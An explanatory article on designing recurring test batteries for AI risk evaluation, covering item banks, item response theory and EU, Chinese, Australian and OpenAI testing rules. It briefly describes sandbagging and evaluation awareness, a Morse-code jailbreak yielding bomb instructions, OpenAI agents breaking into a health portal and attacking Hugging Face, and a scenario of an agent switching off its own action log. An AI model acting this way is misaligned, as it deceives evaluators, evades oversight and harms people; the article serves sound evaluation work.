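# Recurring test batteries for evaluating the risks of AI systems before and after release

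## What a recurring test battery is

A recurring test battery is a planned set of tests that a developer or outside evaluator runs on an AI system before release and again at scheduled times or after specified changes. Each round draws its questions from a larger stock, and the results inform the decision whether to release the system, hold it back or put stronger protections around it. The idea is much older than AI. Examination boards that test new candidates every year face most of the same problems, and much of the vocabulary comes from psychometrics, the branch of psychology that measures traits that can't be observed directly, such as intelligence or self-control.

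### A small example

Suppose an evaluator has 5,000 prompts, 1,000 in each of five risk areas: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation of people, loss of human control over the system, and harm to vulnerable users. Each prompt, together with the rule for scoring the response, is an item, and the 5,000 items make up the item bank. Four times a year, the evaluator draws 50 items from each area and runs all 250 on the system. The 250 items drawn in January are one form, and those drawn in April are another. Within a form, the 50 items on each risk area are a test, and the five tests together are the battery.

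Chance alone should not settle which items go into a form. If January's form happened to hold 70 items on cyberattacks and April's only 30, the overall result could move although the system had not. The remedy is a blueprint, the written plan that fixes how many items of each kind every form must contain. For the imaginary battery it might look like this:

| Risk area | Capability items | Propensity items | Safeguard items | Total |
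|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | 25 | 5 | 20 | 50 |
| Cyberattacks | 25 | 5 | 20 | 50 |
| Manipulation | 15 | 20 | 15 | 50 |
| Loss of control | 20 | 30 | 0 | 50 |
| Harm to vulnerable users | 0 | 25 | 25 | 50 |
| Whole form | 85 | 85 | 80 | 250 |

At 250 items a sitting and four sittings a year, the bank lasts five years if no item ever comes back.

Romero, Li and colleagues (2026) released a bank of this size in *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement*. It has 8,376 items on 28 tendencies, such as risk aversion and altruism, or about 300 per tendency. The items for each tendency are divided equally among six target ranges, which is effectively a blueprint.

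### Capability, propensity and safeguard tests

Each column of the table shows a different kind of test. A capability test measures what a system can do when the evaluator tries to get its best performance. A propensity test measures what it tends to do when it has a choice. A safeguard test measures whether refusals, filters and other protections hold. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the United States, the European Union and Kenya, makes the same distinctions in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide for outside evaluators.

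Different kinds of test need different versions of the system. *Preliminary Taxonomy of Pre-Deployment Frontier AI Safety Evaluations*, from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, places capability tests before developers add guardrails and safeguard tests after. It allows capability tests to use every available aid: further training, careful prompting, and scaffolding (software around the model that gives it tools and steps to follow).

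The same prompt can appear in two different test items, because the scoring rule is part of the item. For example, an evaluator might use a prompt about one step in growing a dangerous pathogen to test both capability and safeguards. In the capability test, the evaluator gives the prompt to a version of the model that does not refuse and counts a correct answer as a pass. In the safeguard test, the evaluator gives it to the release version and counts a refusal as a pass. A 90% pass rate is bad news on the capability test, since the system can do most of what the evaluator feared, but on the safeguard test it is good news, or at least better than 60%, so adding the two rates together would produce a meaningless number.

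Some researchers reverse the capability scale so that a higher score is always better. Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*, did this with WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice questions on biology relevant to bioweapons, by counting each correct answer as unsafe. Either convention works, but readers of a score need to know which one the evaluator used. The same goes for a cut score, which separates a pass from a fail, or one set of required safeguards from the next. In the example, more than 10 passes on the 25 cyberattack capability items might require the developer to add stronger filters before release.

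A system that refuses every request is useless, but it passes every safeguard item that rewards refusal. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) compared models on two sets of harmful requests and one set of harmless requests that look harmful. Models that were better at refusing the harmful requests tended to be worse at answering the harmless ones, with correlations between −0.67 and −0.77. A sensible blueprint therefore reserves some safeguard items for harmless requests and counts answering them as a pass.

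A system may do worse with either too much or too little of a propensity. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a choice between a certain $10, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500, which have expected values of $10, $15 and $5. A reckless system takes the 1% chance, and an over-cautious one takes the certain $10. Only a system with a moderate appetite for risk takes the 50% chance, which has the highest expected value. The evaluator has to state the acceptable range beforehand, and a result can fall above or below it.

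Each kind of test can also fail in a different way. A capability test understates the danger if the model holds back. Evaluators call this sandbagging, which means that a model deliberately misrepresents its usual behaviour or ability in a test. A propensity test is more vulnerable to evaluation awareness, which means that a model recognises it is being tested. If it does, its good behaviour in the test may reveal little about how it behaves elsewhere.

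### Why testing has to recur

An AI system may change after it passes a test, because developers retrain models, adjust filters and connect new tools. The Frontier Model Forum recommends repeating safeguard tests when the mix of training data or the protections change, when a developer trains the model further or adds a tool, and when the model becomes part of a larger system. Truong and Koyejo (2025) point out in *AI Measurement Science* that a test of an AI agent evaluates the model together with its scaffold, which includes its tools. Changing the scaffold therefore changes the system being tested, even if the model stays the same. Outsiders may not learn of a change, because a company that serves a model over the internet can replace it without notice.

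The ways people use a system also change, and users find problems that testers missed. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) cites a system that consistently gave bomb-making instructions to anyone who asked in Morse code. Researchers discovered this only after release. Repeating the original test would not have revealed the problem, but a later version with Morse code items would have.

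Continuous testing is impractical, so evaluators usually leave a safety buffer between tests. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes setting an alarm threshold far enough below the dangerous level that the system should not reach that level before the next test. The tests must run again at a trigger point, which is a time or change fixed in advance. The European Union's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) suggests defining trigger points by elapsed time, training compute or wider user access, among other things.

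Tests become less informative over time. Exposure is any use or disclosure of a test item that lets developers or models learn it. It can lead to contamination, the presence of test items or close copies of them in a model's training data. A correct answer may then only reflect recall. Even if items stay secret, a developer who keeps choosing or adjusting models based on their results on the same items will see scores rise for that reason alone, which is called overfitting by reuse. A test reaches saturation when its items have become so easy that nearly all systems pass and it no longer distinguishes between them. Spagliardi and colleagues found that 67 of 77 models scored above 95% on one widely used set of hostile prompts.

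### The same items or new ones

Suppose the example system scores 60% on the cyberattack capability items in January and 72% in April. If both tests used the same items, the comparison appears fair, but the developer or the model may have learned the items in between. If April's items were all new, nobody had seen them before, but they may have been easier. Nearly every design choice in a recurring battery is a compromise between keeping scores comparable and keeping items from becoming known.

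Truong and Koyejo describe a mild real case in LiveCodeBench, a growing collection of programming problems. Older models were tested on 713 or 880 problems and newer ones on 1,055, so two models' raw percentages may be based on different sets of problems.

The standard compromise keeps a few items and replaces the rest. The items kept across several forms are called anchor items, and they allow linking, which converts scores from one form to the scale of another. If 50 of the 250 items in the example are anchors, each form after the first uses up only 200 new ones, and the bank lasts for 24 sittings, or six years. By then, however, the system's developer has had 24 chances to learn the anchors, on which comparisons between forms depend.

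### Validity, reliability and parallel forms

Validity is whether a test measures what it claims to measure. A test can lack validity even if its scores are comparable from one quarter to the next. Nobody can ethically check whether an amateur could build a bioweapon with a model's help, so evaluators use stand-ins, such as a multiple-choice test on the steps of making a pathogen. A model might do well on that test from textbook knowledge but be little help to someone working in a laboratory. That possibility casts doubt on the test's construct validity, which is how well its items match the ability in question. External validity is whether results hold outside test conditions. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that works on loss of control, called this very difficult to ensure.

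A writer's intention is weak evidence that a test item is valid. Romero and colleagues had one language model write items, each aimed at a stated range of a tendency, and had another judge the range without seeing the label. The stated and judged ranges matched exactly on 30.5% of the items and differed by at most one level at each end on 83.2%. The two models therefore agreed fairly well on roughly what an item is about, but poorly on its exact range.

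Reliability is the consistency of a result. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so two runs of the same form on an unchanged system can give different scores, and using different items adds more variation. *Undesirable Biases in NLP* (van der Wal, Bachmann and colleagues, 2022) describes reliability as how far one can trust the information a measure provides. A reliable test can still be invalid. For example, the textbook-biology test might give the same misleading score every quarter.

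A battery that changes its items should ideally use parallel forms, which are versions of the test on which any system would have the same expected score and the same amount of random error. Building the versions from one blueprint helps but does not guarantee this, because one set of 25 cyberattack items can be harder than another set of 25 on the same topics. To correct for such differences, the evaluator needs a measure of how hard each item is.

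### The two-parameter model

Item response theory supplies that measure. It is a family of statistical models that estimate a system's level and each item's properties from the pattern of passes and failures. The raw material is a table with a row for every system, a column for every item, and a 1 or a 0 in each cell. The version that matters most here is the two-parameter model:

P(pass) = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

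P(pass) is the probability that a given system passes a given item. θ (theta) is the system's level on whatever the test measures, such as dangerous knowledge in a capability test or resistance to misuse in a safeguard test. The item's difficulty, b, is on the same scale as θ. When θ equals b, the exponent is zero and the probability of passing is exactly one half. The item's discrimination, a, determines how sharply the item separates systems just below b from those just above it. The zero of the scale is a convention, often set at the average level of the systems whose answers were used in the estimates.

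For an item with a = 1.5 and b = 1 and a system at θ = 0, −a(θ − b) is 1.5. Since exp(1.5) is about 4.48, the probability is 1/(1 + 4.48), or about 0.18. The table adds two more levels of θ and a second item with the same b but a lower a.

| System's level θ | P(pass) with a = 1.5, b = 1 | P(pass) with a = 0.5, b = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.18 | 0.38 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.82 | 0.62 |

Between θ = 0 and θ = 2, the pass rate rises by 64 percentage points on the sharp item and by 24 on the blunt one, so a pass on the sharp item is much better evidence of a system's θ.

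The formula also gives the change in difficulty that would explain the rise from January to April. If every item has a = 1, a pass rate of 60% corresponds to θ − b = 0.41 and one of 72% to θ − b = 0.94, so April's items would have to be easier by 0.54 on the scale for an unchanged system to show the whole rise. Because θ and b are separate quantities, an evaluator who knows the difficulties can tell an easier form from a stronger system and, as Fonseca Rivera and colleagues note, can place models on a common scale even if they answered different items. Knowing the difficulties is the hard part, because someone has to estimate them from real answers and link new items to the old scale before the comparison works.

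The model assumes that one θ accounts for all the answers, but when Fonseca Rivera and colleagues fitted it to eight safety benchmarks, one factor explained only 47% of the variation in models' levels, while three explained 77%. A battery should therefore report a separate level for each thing it tests. The formula also lets the chance of a pass fall towards zero, but blind guessing on a question with four options succeeds a quarter of the time. Adding a parameter for guessing improved the fit on only one of the eight benchmarks, and by only one of the two usual criteria, but those benchmarks scored written responses, so the result may not apply to multiple-choice batteries.

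For propensities with an acceptable band, Romero-Alvarado and colleagues multiply two such curves, one rising at the band's lower limit and one falling at its upper limit, and rescale the product so that it peaks at 1. Without the upper limit, this reduces to the two-parameter model.

### What falls outside a battery

Unlike a recurring test battery, open-ended red teaming has testers improvise attacks on a system and follow up on whatever works. It is useful for finding dangers nobody has thought of, but because the attacks differ from one exercise to the next, it doesn't produce a score that can be compared with last quarter's. Each method can help the other. For example, an attack that a red team discovers can become a dozen items in the battery's item bank.

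Monitoring of live use relies on user complaints, incident reports and logs, so the evaluator controls neither the questions nor who asks them. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* lists this monitoring as a duty separate from model evaluation. An audit examines a company's procedures. An auditor might ask who receives the battery's results and whether anyone at the company has the authority to stop a release.

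## What laws, standards and company policies require, and how often

A law can require an AI developer to test its systems, publish its safety policy, or let outsiders examine its work. Only a testing requirement makes a recurring battery necessary, because a company could publish a new policy every year without running any tests. The European Union's rules go into detail about when to test again, while China's go into detail about how many test items to use.

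### The AI Act and its Code of Practice

The EU AI Act's *Article 55* covers general-purpose AI models "with systemic risk", which are roughly the most advanced models, whose failure or misuse could do widespread harm in the EU. Providers of these models must evaluate them with "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art", and must carry out and document adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make the model misbehave. *Article 55 Obligations for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models with Systemic Risk*, from the law firm Mishcon de Reya, reproduces the article's next point, which requires providers to assess and reduce systemic risks from the model's development, release or use. Neither point specifies how often to test, how many test items to use or what score counts as a pass.

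These duties have applied since 2 August 2025. The European Commission could enforce them only from a year later, by demanding information, gaining access to models or ordering recalls (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025). *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) has since amended the Act, so readers who want the exact wording will need a consolidated version.

The detail is in the Safety and Security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, which independent experts drafted. Signing is voluntary. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 companies that have signed the whole Code, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. xAI has signed only the safety chapter, and Meta is not on the list. Companies that do not sign must still comply with the Act. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*,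 they must show compliance by other adequate means and report their measures to the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises these models.

### Light tests at trigger points, a full assessment before release

Each signatory writes a Framework, its standing policy for managing systemic risks. The Framework must name and justify the trigger points at which the company runs "lighter-touch" evaluations, such as automated ones. These evaluations do not have to meet the Code's quality rules. A company may base its trigger points on elapsed time, training compute, user access, stages of development, the computing power a model uses when answering, or the tools and permissions it has.

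The Code sets no default interval between rounds of testing. If training compute grew a hundredfold, a company that tests at every doubling would run six rounds, and one that tests at every tenfold increase would run two. Either company could comply if it justified its choice.

The results of these light tests, together with incident reports and monitoring after release, determine whether the company must widen or deepen its testing or carry out a full assessment. In a full assessment, the company identifies the systemic risks, analyses each one and decides whether it is acceptable. If a risk is not acceptable, the company adds protections and repeats the assessment. It must complete a full assessment before it places a model on the market, whatever the light tests showed.

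A battery can supply much, but not all, of the evidence for a full assessment. Signatories to the Code may use question-and-answer sets, practical tasks and benchmarks. They must also do open-ended testing to look for unexpected behaviour.

Signatories also set their own thresholds. For each systemic risk on the Code's fixed list, a company must define measurable tiers based on what the model can do, including at least one tier that the model has not reached. It must then leave a safety margin to allow for later improvements in the model, tests that failed to bring out its full ability, and safeguards that users get round. Google DeepMind's early alarm threshold serves a similar purpose. The Code does not fix the size of the margin, so two companies with identical test results could reach different decisions.

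### When a full assessment has to be repeated

Before release, a signatory to the Code sends the AI Office a Model Report, which contains its test results and its reasons for judging the risks acceptable. Under Measure 7.6, the company must update the report whenever it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined those reasons. Further training, a new tool, a different pattern of use, or a serious incident involving a similar model can be grounds. An update requires a full assessment, but the company need not redo the parts of the earlier one that still hold.

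When a company chooses to make a change that would materially affect what its model can do, it must finish the assessment and the updated report before users get the change. For example, if it releases a model in January and wants to connect a web browser in April that would have such an effect, it must finish both before users get the browser. For changes the company did not choose, the deadline is "a reasonable amount of time" after it becomes aware of them.

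Among other grounds, Measure 7.6 requires a company to reopen its report if new developments materially undermine the external validity of its evaluations, or suggest for some other reason that its assessment was materially inaccurate. A leak of the test items would plausibly count. If a developer discovers in June that the test items it used in January were in the training data, it may have to test again with new items even though the model has not changed.

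A signatory must also give the AI Office an updated report on each of its most capable models on the market at least every six months. It may skip the update if the model's capabilities, propensities and affordances have not changed since the last report, or if it will release a more capable model in less than a month.

The case for exempting unchanged models from the six-month deadline is weaker for safeguard tests, because users can discover a new way around a model's refusals, as they did with Morse code, even when the model hasn't changed. The exception removes only the deadline, so a company that learns of such an attack may still have to update its report. But without a scheduled test, the company has to learn of the attack some other way.

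A further exception depends directly on comparing scores. A signatory can treat a model as "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model if it meets three conditions:

- The company foresees no materially different way for the risk to arise.
- On relevant, up-to-date lightweight benchmarks, the new model scores no higher than the reference model, within a negligible margin of error.
- The company knows of no other difference, such as a change in architecture or safeguards, that would materially increase the risk.

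The reference model must have been through a full assessment or have been on the market before the Code was published, and the company must have no other reason to think it unsafe. The company doesn't have to file the six-monthly report for a model that qualifies for the exception on every identified risk, and it doesn't need outside evaluators for any risk on which the model qualifies. Benchmark saturation is therefore a legal problem as well as a statistical one. If both models score 98% on a test of dangerous biology, the benchmark can't show whether the new one is much more capable. The company must allow a wide margin for measurement error, and a test designer who expects to rely on the exception should also include items hard enough to separate the two models.

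Measure 1.3 of the Code requires a signatory to review its Framework within 12 months of placing a model on the market, or sooner if it has reason to think that the Framework is inadequate or is not being followed. The company checks whether the Framework suits the models and uses it expects over the next year, and whether staff have kept to it. The review does not require the company to run any tests, although it would be hard to judge the Framework well without recent test results.

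### The quality of the tests

Appendix 3 of the Code requires tests in a full assessment to have internal and external validity and to be reproducible by other researchers. Internal validity here means that the results are as accurate as possible within the test setting. The glossary suggests ways to show this, including large enough samples, repeated runs and measures of statistical power (the chance that a test detects a real difference). It also suggests keeping test data out of training, for example by respecting canary strings, which are distinctive marker texts that evaluators put in test files so that developers can find those files and remove them from training data. These are examples rather than fixed requirements, and none comes with a number, so a "large enough" sample could be 50 items or 5,000.

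The rules on elicitation, which means drawing out a model's full ability, are firmer. Evaluators must be at least as skilled as the people likely to misuse the model, and they must try to minimise sandbagging. They must also give the model tools and scaffolding similar to those it will have in use, so a company does not comply if it tests a bare model and then sells it as an agent with a browser and a code editor.

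Evaluators also need suitable access, including, where appropriate, to the model version with the fewest safeguards. For most risks and methods, the Code treats at least 20 business days as an appropriate time to design or adapt the tests, run them and analyse the results. At that pace, four full rounds a year would take 80 business days, which is a good reason to use lighter tests between full assessments.

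Independent outside evaluators must also test the model, unless it qualifies as similarly safe or safer, or the company searched early and found no qualified evaluators. The Code gives a public call open for 20 business days as an example of such a search. If the search fails, the company must account for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

The Code gives outside evaluators' test items some protection from exposure. A company may not store or analyse the inputs and outputs of the evaluators' test runs without their express permission, and in tests after release it also may not train on them. The Code has no equally strict rule for items the company writes itself, so the only barrier between its training and evaluation teams may be one the company has chosen to set up.

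The Model Report also exposes some test items, because it must include at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. If the imaginary battery's five tests count as five evaluations, every report gives the AI Office at least 25 samples from a form of 250 items. Officials have to treat the report as confidential, so the risk is small, but the designer should still record which items have been disclosed.

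### China's numerical standard

China's national standard GB/T 45654-2025, the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), took effect on 1 November 2025. The "T" marks it as recommended, but it supports the process by which companies file and register generative AI services with the authorities. It mainly targets services that can shape public opinion or mobilise people. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, which published the English translation, considers it unclear how enforceable the stricter measures are, given the fierce competition among Chinese companies and the speed at which they release models.

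The main text's central requirement is that at least 90% of a model's sampled output be free of 31 types of risk. Eight types fall under violations of "socialist core values", nine under discrimination, five under commercial violations and seven under violations of other people's rights. The remaining two concern inaccurate or unhelpful answers in sensitive services such as medical information. The 90% applies to the model's output before any other processing, so a company can't meet it by filtering out bad answers before users see them.

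This mostly tests for harmful content. The list has no category for dangerous capabilities, such as skill at cyberattacks, so a model could pass easily while becoming much more useful to an attacker.

Companies must also have a procedure for reassessing safety after "important" updates and upgrades. The standard does not specify how large an update must be to count as important. An assessor following its appendix only checks that the company has a safety record for each such update.

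Appendix B describes how to build the item banks and run the tests. It is labeled "for reference", so its figures have a weaker status than the 90% rule, although the rule cites the appendix for the test method.

| Item bank | Minimum size | Minimum coverage | Items drawn at random | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generated content | 2,000 | 50 for each of 17 risk types, 20 for each of the other 14 | 1,000 for human checks and 1,000 for automated checks | At least 90% free of listed risks |
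| Questions to refuse | 500 | 20 for each of 17 risk types | 300 | At least 95% refused |
| Questions to answer | 500 | 20 for each listed topic | 300 | At most 5% refused |

The coverage rule for generated content accounts for only 1,130 of the 2,000 items (17 × 50 + 14 × 20), so the designer can choose how to distribute the other 870. The rule sets the makeup of the bank but not of the test form, which is drawn from it at random. A risk type with 20 items in a bank of 2,000 would contribute about 10 to a draw of 1,000, and sometimes noticeably fewer.

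The pass mark also applies to all the risks combined. Suppose a model fails every item on three risk types that have 50 items each and passes everything else. It would fail about 75 items in a draw of 1,000 and score about 92.5%, which is above the pass mark even allowing for the two points or so that chance might add or subtract. A company that wants to catch a failure like this needs a pass mark for each risk as well as one for the whole test.

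Under Appendix B, companies update the question banks at least once a month, but it sets no minimum share of questions to replace. One new question a month would satisfy the wording, though not the purpose. The smallest bank allowed has 2,000 questions, and two independent draws of 1,000 would together use about three quarters of them, so a single assessment could expose most of the bank.

One of the standard's examples of good practice is to build a bank of questions that provoke risky answers, use it to optimise the model, and then test the model again. If a company uses the same bank for tuning and for the 90% test, the result may rise because the model has overfitted to those questions. The provisions on test banks do not require companies to use separate questions for tuning and testing.

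Many of the numbers come from an earlier document, National Technical Committee 260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024). Its main text included the test method, which required companies to draw 1,000 items and reach 90% in each of three checks, by people, by keywords and by a classification model (software that sorts answers into categories). The bank of 2,000 and the monthly update were recommendations, and missing them did not affect the overall result. The 2025 standard moved the draw of 1,000 into the reference appendix, merged the two automated checks, and added coverage of every language and medium that the service supports.

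The 2024 document is also more explicit about who does the testing. A company could assess itself or hire a third party. If it assessed itself, three people in positions of responsibility, including the company's legal representative, had to sign the report. A company that missed some requirements received the result "partially met" and had to explain why.

### Australia's proposed law

Australia is further behind, and the emphasis of its plans has changed. In October 2026 the assistant minister Andrew Charlton described a law that would set a standard for how companies manage risk, while the companies would find, test and report the risks themselves. According to the news report *Австралия пойдёт по пути техники безопасности* (2026), he argued that voluntary codes are often too weak when companies are under competitive pressure, and that detailed rules go out of date as new models replace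 old ones. He drew comparisons with workplace safety and banking supervision, among other fields.

A month later, on 10 November, the Australian government promised mandatory protections enforced by a new regulator, following the disclosure that an OpenAI agent had broken into a government health-data portal in June. Under the proposals, according to Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026), companies would have to identify and manage serious risks, publish safety frameworks, report incidents rapidly and "allow independent evaluation of their models". Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* reports that officials said the country's AI Safety Institute would carry out the independent assessments.

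Requiring a company to allow evaluations does not ensure that anyone performs them. If the institute has staff for two evaluations a year, a company that makes ten important changes could meet its obligation while outsiders tested only two of them. The Australian Computer Society, which represents technology workers, raised a similar concern, asking where the qualified testers would come from. *Australia to set up AI safety regulator with powers to penalise companies* (Mayger, 2026) reported that the government was still writing the legislation on the day of the announcement, so the law could still add a testing schedule. The announcement did not include a start date or a threshold for which models the law would cover.

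### OpenAI's own rules

In April 2025, safety evaluations were still voluntary in the United States and Britain, as The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* noted, so a company's commitment to testing often came from its own policy. OpenAI's policy, the Preparedness Framework, dates from 2023. The 2025 revision has two levels of dangerous capability: "High", which requires OpenAI to have safeguards before deployment, and "Critical", which also requires them during development.

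OpenAI planned to rely more on automated tests, backed by closer reviews, because it was updating models more often without retraining them from scratch. This resembles the European mixture of light and full assessments. However, OpenAI's management makes the final decision. The company also reserved the right to adjust its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk model without comparable protections, so a cut score in a company policy can change for reasons unrelated to the model being tested.

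In August 2026, OpenAI could not rule out that its Astra model had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity in its Preparedness Framework. The company said it would ask government agencies and independent safety organisations to test the model's cyber capabilities before deployment, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026). Later that month, OpenAI was rewriting the framework, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*.

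OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes the company's newer practice of evaluating a model and its safeguards at each stage as the model moves from research to use by employees and then to outside customers. The model needs a safety review before it can advance to the next stage. The review before internal use usefully supplements the European timetable, whose only fixed deadline for a full pre-release assessment is the day the model goes on the market. An agent can do damage before it has any customers, as OpenAI found in July 2026 when its agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face. OpenAI has also signed the European Code, so it must also meet the six-month rule for the models it sells in Europe.

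### What the designer still has to decide

These requirements leave much of the testing plan undecided. The European duty to reassess applies after a "material" change and the Chinese one after an "important" update, so somebody has to list which changes count before the first one happens. Otherwise, the people waiting to release the system may also be the ones deciding whether to test it again. For example, a designer might require a light test after any change to a filter and a full test after further training or the addition of a tool.

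There are also no rules for comparing results over time. Suppose a Chinese service passes with 91% in May and fails with 89% in June, after the monthly update to the item bank. Without anchor items, nobody can tell whether the model got worse or the questions got harder. The European Code has companies report how scores compare across model versions, but it provides no method for linking test forms that use different items.

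The designer also has to decide how many items to replace and who may see them. A company that operates in both Europe and China can't solve this by adopting the larger number from each text, because the Chinese bank tests for different risks and would reveal little about the dangerous capabilities that matter under the European Code. The company needs a separate blueprint for each, even if the same staff and software run both sets of tests.

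| Text | Trigger | Depth of test | Who tests | Item numbers | Renewal or secrecy of items |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | No interval | Evaluation, including adversarial testing | Provider is responsible | None | None |
| *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, light tests | Points the company chooses and justifies | Light, often automated | Company | None | None |
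| *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, full assessment | Before release; after material changes; every six months for the most capable models, with exceptions | Full, under Appendix 3 | Company and, with exceptions, outside evaluators | None; "large enough" samples are one suggested sign of quality | No renewal rule; limits on the company's use of outside evaluators' test data |
| *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, Framework review | Every 12 months, or sooner with cause | Review of the policy, with no test required | Company | Not applicable | Not applicable |
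| State Administration for Market Regulation, main text | Important updates and upgrades | Safety assessment; 90% pass mark | Company | None | Continuous updating given as an example |
| State Administration for Market Regulation, Appendix B (for reference) | Same as main text | Human and automated checks | Company or outside assessor | Bank of 2,000; draws of 1,000; minimum for each risk | Monthly updating; no share fixed; no secrecy rule |
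| National Technical Committee 260, 2024 | Filing; important updates | Human, keyword and classifier checks | Company or hired third party | Much the same as Appendix B | Monthly updating recommended; no secrecy rule |
| Australia's proposal | Not announced | Independent evaluation | AI Safety Institute | Not announced | Not announced |
| OpenAI, practice in November 2026 | Before a model moves to the next stage | Evaluation of model and safeguards, then a safety review | Company, with outside testers for Astra | Company decides | Company decides |

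## Deciding which risks the battery covers

The example battery gives each of its five risk areas 50 items. This equal split, though easy to remember, is hard to justify. A better blueprint starts from the harms. The designer lists the risks, describes how each could lead to harm, identifies which test result would be a warning sign, and only then divides the items among the risks.

### From a risk to a test item

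The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* requires every signatory to assess four risks: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; loss of human control over a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and manipulation of large populations or powerful decision-makers. Signatories must also look for other risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole, taking account of serious incidents and near misses. The Code's examples include risks to public mental health and to democratic processes. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown, thinks the Code's safety chapter may indicate which norms will shape expectations worldwide, so the four mandatory risks are a sensible starting point even for a company that sells nothing in Europe.

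A legal list can still leave out an important risk. Under the Code, a risk is systemic only if it is specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models. Harm to vulnerable users, the example's fifth area, might not meet that condition, because a much weaker chatbot can also encourage someone to stop eating. A designer who wants to test for it may have to add it for other reasons.

The next step is to write a harm scenario for each risk. The Code requires scenarios but leaves their number and detail to the company. A useful scenario specifies who acts, what they get from the system and what happens next. For example, a scenario about a small criminal group locking a hospital's records narrows the choice of test items considerably, whereas "cyber misuse" alone could justify an item on almost any topic in computer security.

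| Risk | Harm scenario | What the battery has to test |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber misuse | A criminal group with ordinary programming skills uses the system to break into a hospital's network and lock its records | Capability: finding and exploiting the flaw. Safeguard: refusing or blocking the request |
| Biological misuse | A person with some laboratory training asks the system why a pathogen culture keeps failing | Capability: solving practical laboratory problems. Safeguard: refusing or blocking the request |
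| Loss of control | An agent that maintains a company's servers switches off the log of its own actions to finish a job faster | Capability: evading oversight. Propensity: doing so unasked |
| Manipulation | A political group uses the system to hold thousands of private chats that spread false beliefs among voters | Capability: changing people's beliefs. Propensity: deceiving people unasked. Safeguard: refusing to run the campaign |

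Some events fit two rows of the table. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, they carried out a cyberattack, but no criminal had asked them to. This table puts an item based on that event under loss of control, because the failure lies in the system's own behavior. Whichever row the designer picks, every form of the battery has to use it, or the results for both rows will shift even when the system's behavior hasn't changed.

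### Dividing up the items

Adding items makes a result more precise. A severe risk deserves more items because a wrong answer about it does more harm. An uncertain result also calls for more items. If a system solved every cyber item last quarter, including the hardest, the evaluator will learn little from another 50 of the same kind. A score close to the cut score needs more items than one far from it because it has to be measured more precisely.

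A simple method is to score each risk from 1 to 3 on severity, uncertainty and required precision, and to allot items in proportion to its total score. In the example, the test for vulnerable users keeps its 50 items and the evaluator reserves 25 for newly discovered problems. That leaves 175 items for the other four risks, whose scores add up to 25, so each point gets seven items.

| Risk | Severity | Uncertainty | Precision | Points | Items | Capability | Propensity | Safeguard |
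|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber misuse | 2 | 2 | 3 | 7 | 49 | 28 | 0 | 21 |
| Biological misuse | 3 | 1 | 2 | 6 | 42 | 14 | 0 | 28 |
| Loss of control | 3 | 3 | 1 | 7 | 49 | 14 | 35 | 0 |
| Manipulation | 1 | 3 | 1 | 5 | 35 | 14 | 7 | 14 |
| Total | | | | 25 | 175 | 70 | 42 | 63 |

The scores are judgements about an imaginary system. Its developer already assumes that it has dangerous biological knowledge, so uncertainty there is low and most of the biology items test whether the filters work. The battery can measure loss of control with little precision because a single clear case of the system switching off its own log would prompt an investigation. Manipulation scores low on severity because the system has few users and this harm grows with the number of users.

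The Code lists features that make a systemic risk worse, which can help fill in the severity column. A risk is worse, for example, if the harm spreads faster than anyone can respond, sets off other harms, is hard to reverse, or takes only a few people to cause. Signatories must already estimate the probability and severity of each risk, so they can reuse those estimates here.

The choice of formula is a matter of judgment. If the designer multiplied the three scores instead of adding them, cyber misuse would get 70 items instead of 49, and manipulation would drop from 35 to about 18. It's best to choose the formula, and a minimum number of items for each risk, before anyone fills in the scores, because people who can see the resulting item counts may be tempted to adjust the scores to get the counts they want.

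### Languages, tools and turns

A system that refuses a request in English may comply in another language, or after ten turns (a turn is one request and one response). A system that is harmless in a chat window may be dangerous when it has access to a command line. The blueprint therefore needs to set a minimum number of test items for conditions such as language, conversation length and tool access, as well as for each subject.

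| Risk | Items | Not in English | With tools | More than one turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber misuse | 49 | 10 | 35 | 35 |
| Biological misuse | 42 | 14 | 7 | 21 |
| Loss of control | 49 | 5 | 49 | 49 |
| Manipulation | 35 | 20 | 5 | 30 |

One item can count towards several minimums. All the loss-of-control items involve tools and several turns because the scenario concerns an agent carrying out a task. Most manipulation items also need several turns, which is consistent with the Code's emphasis on long conversations and personal targeting as features of this risk.

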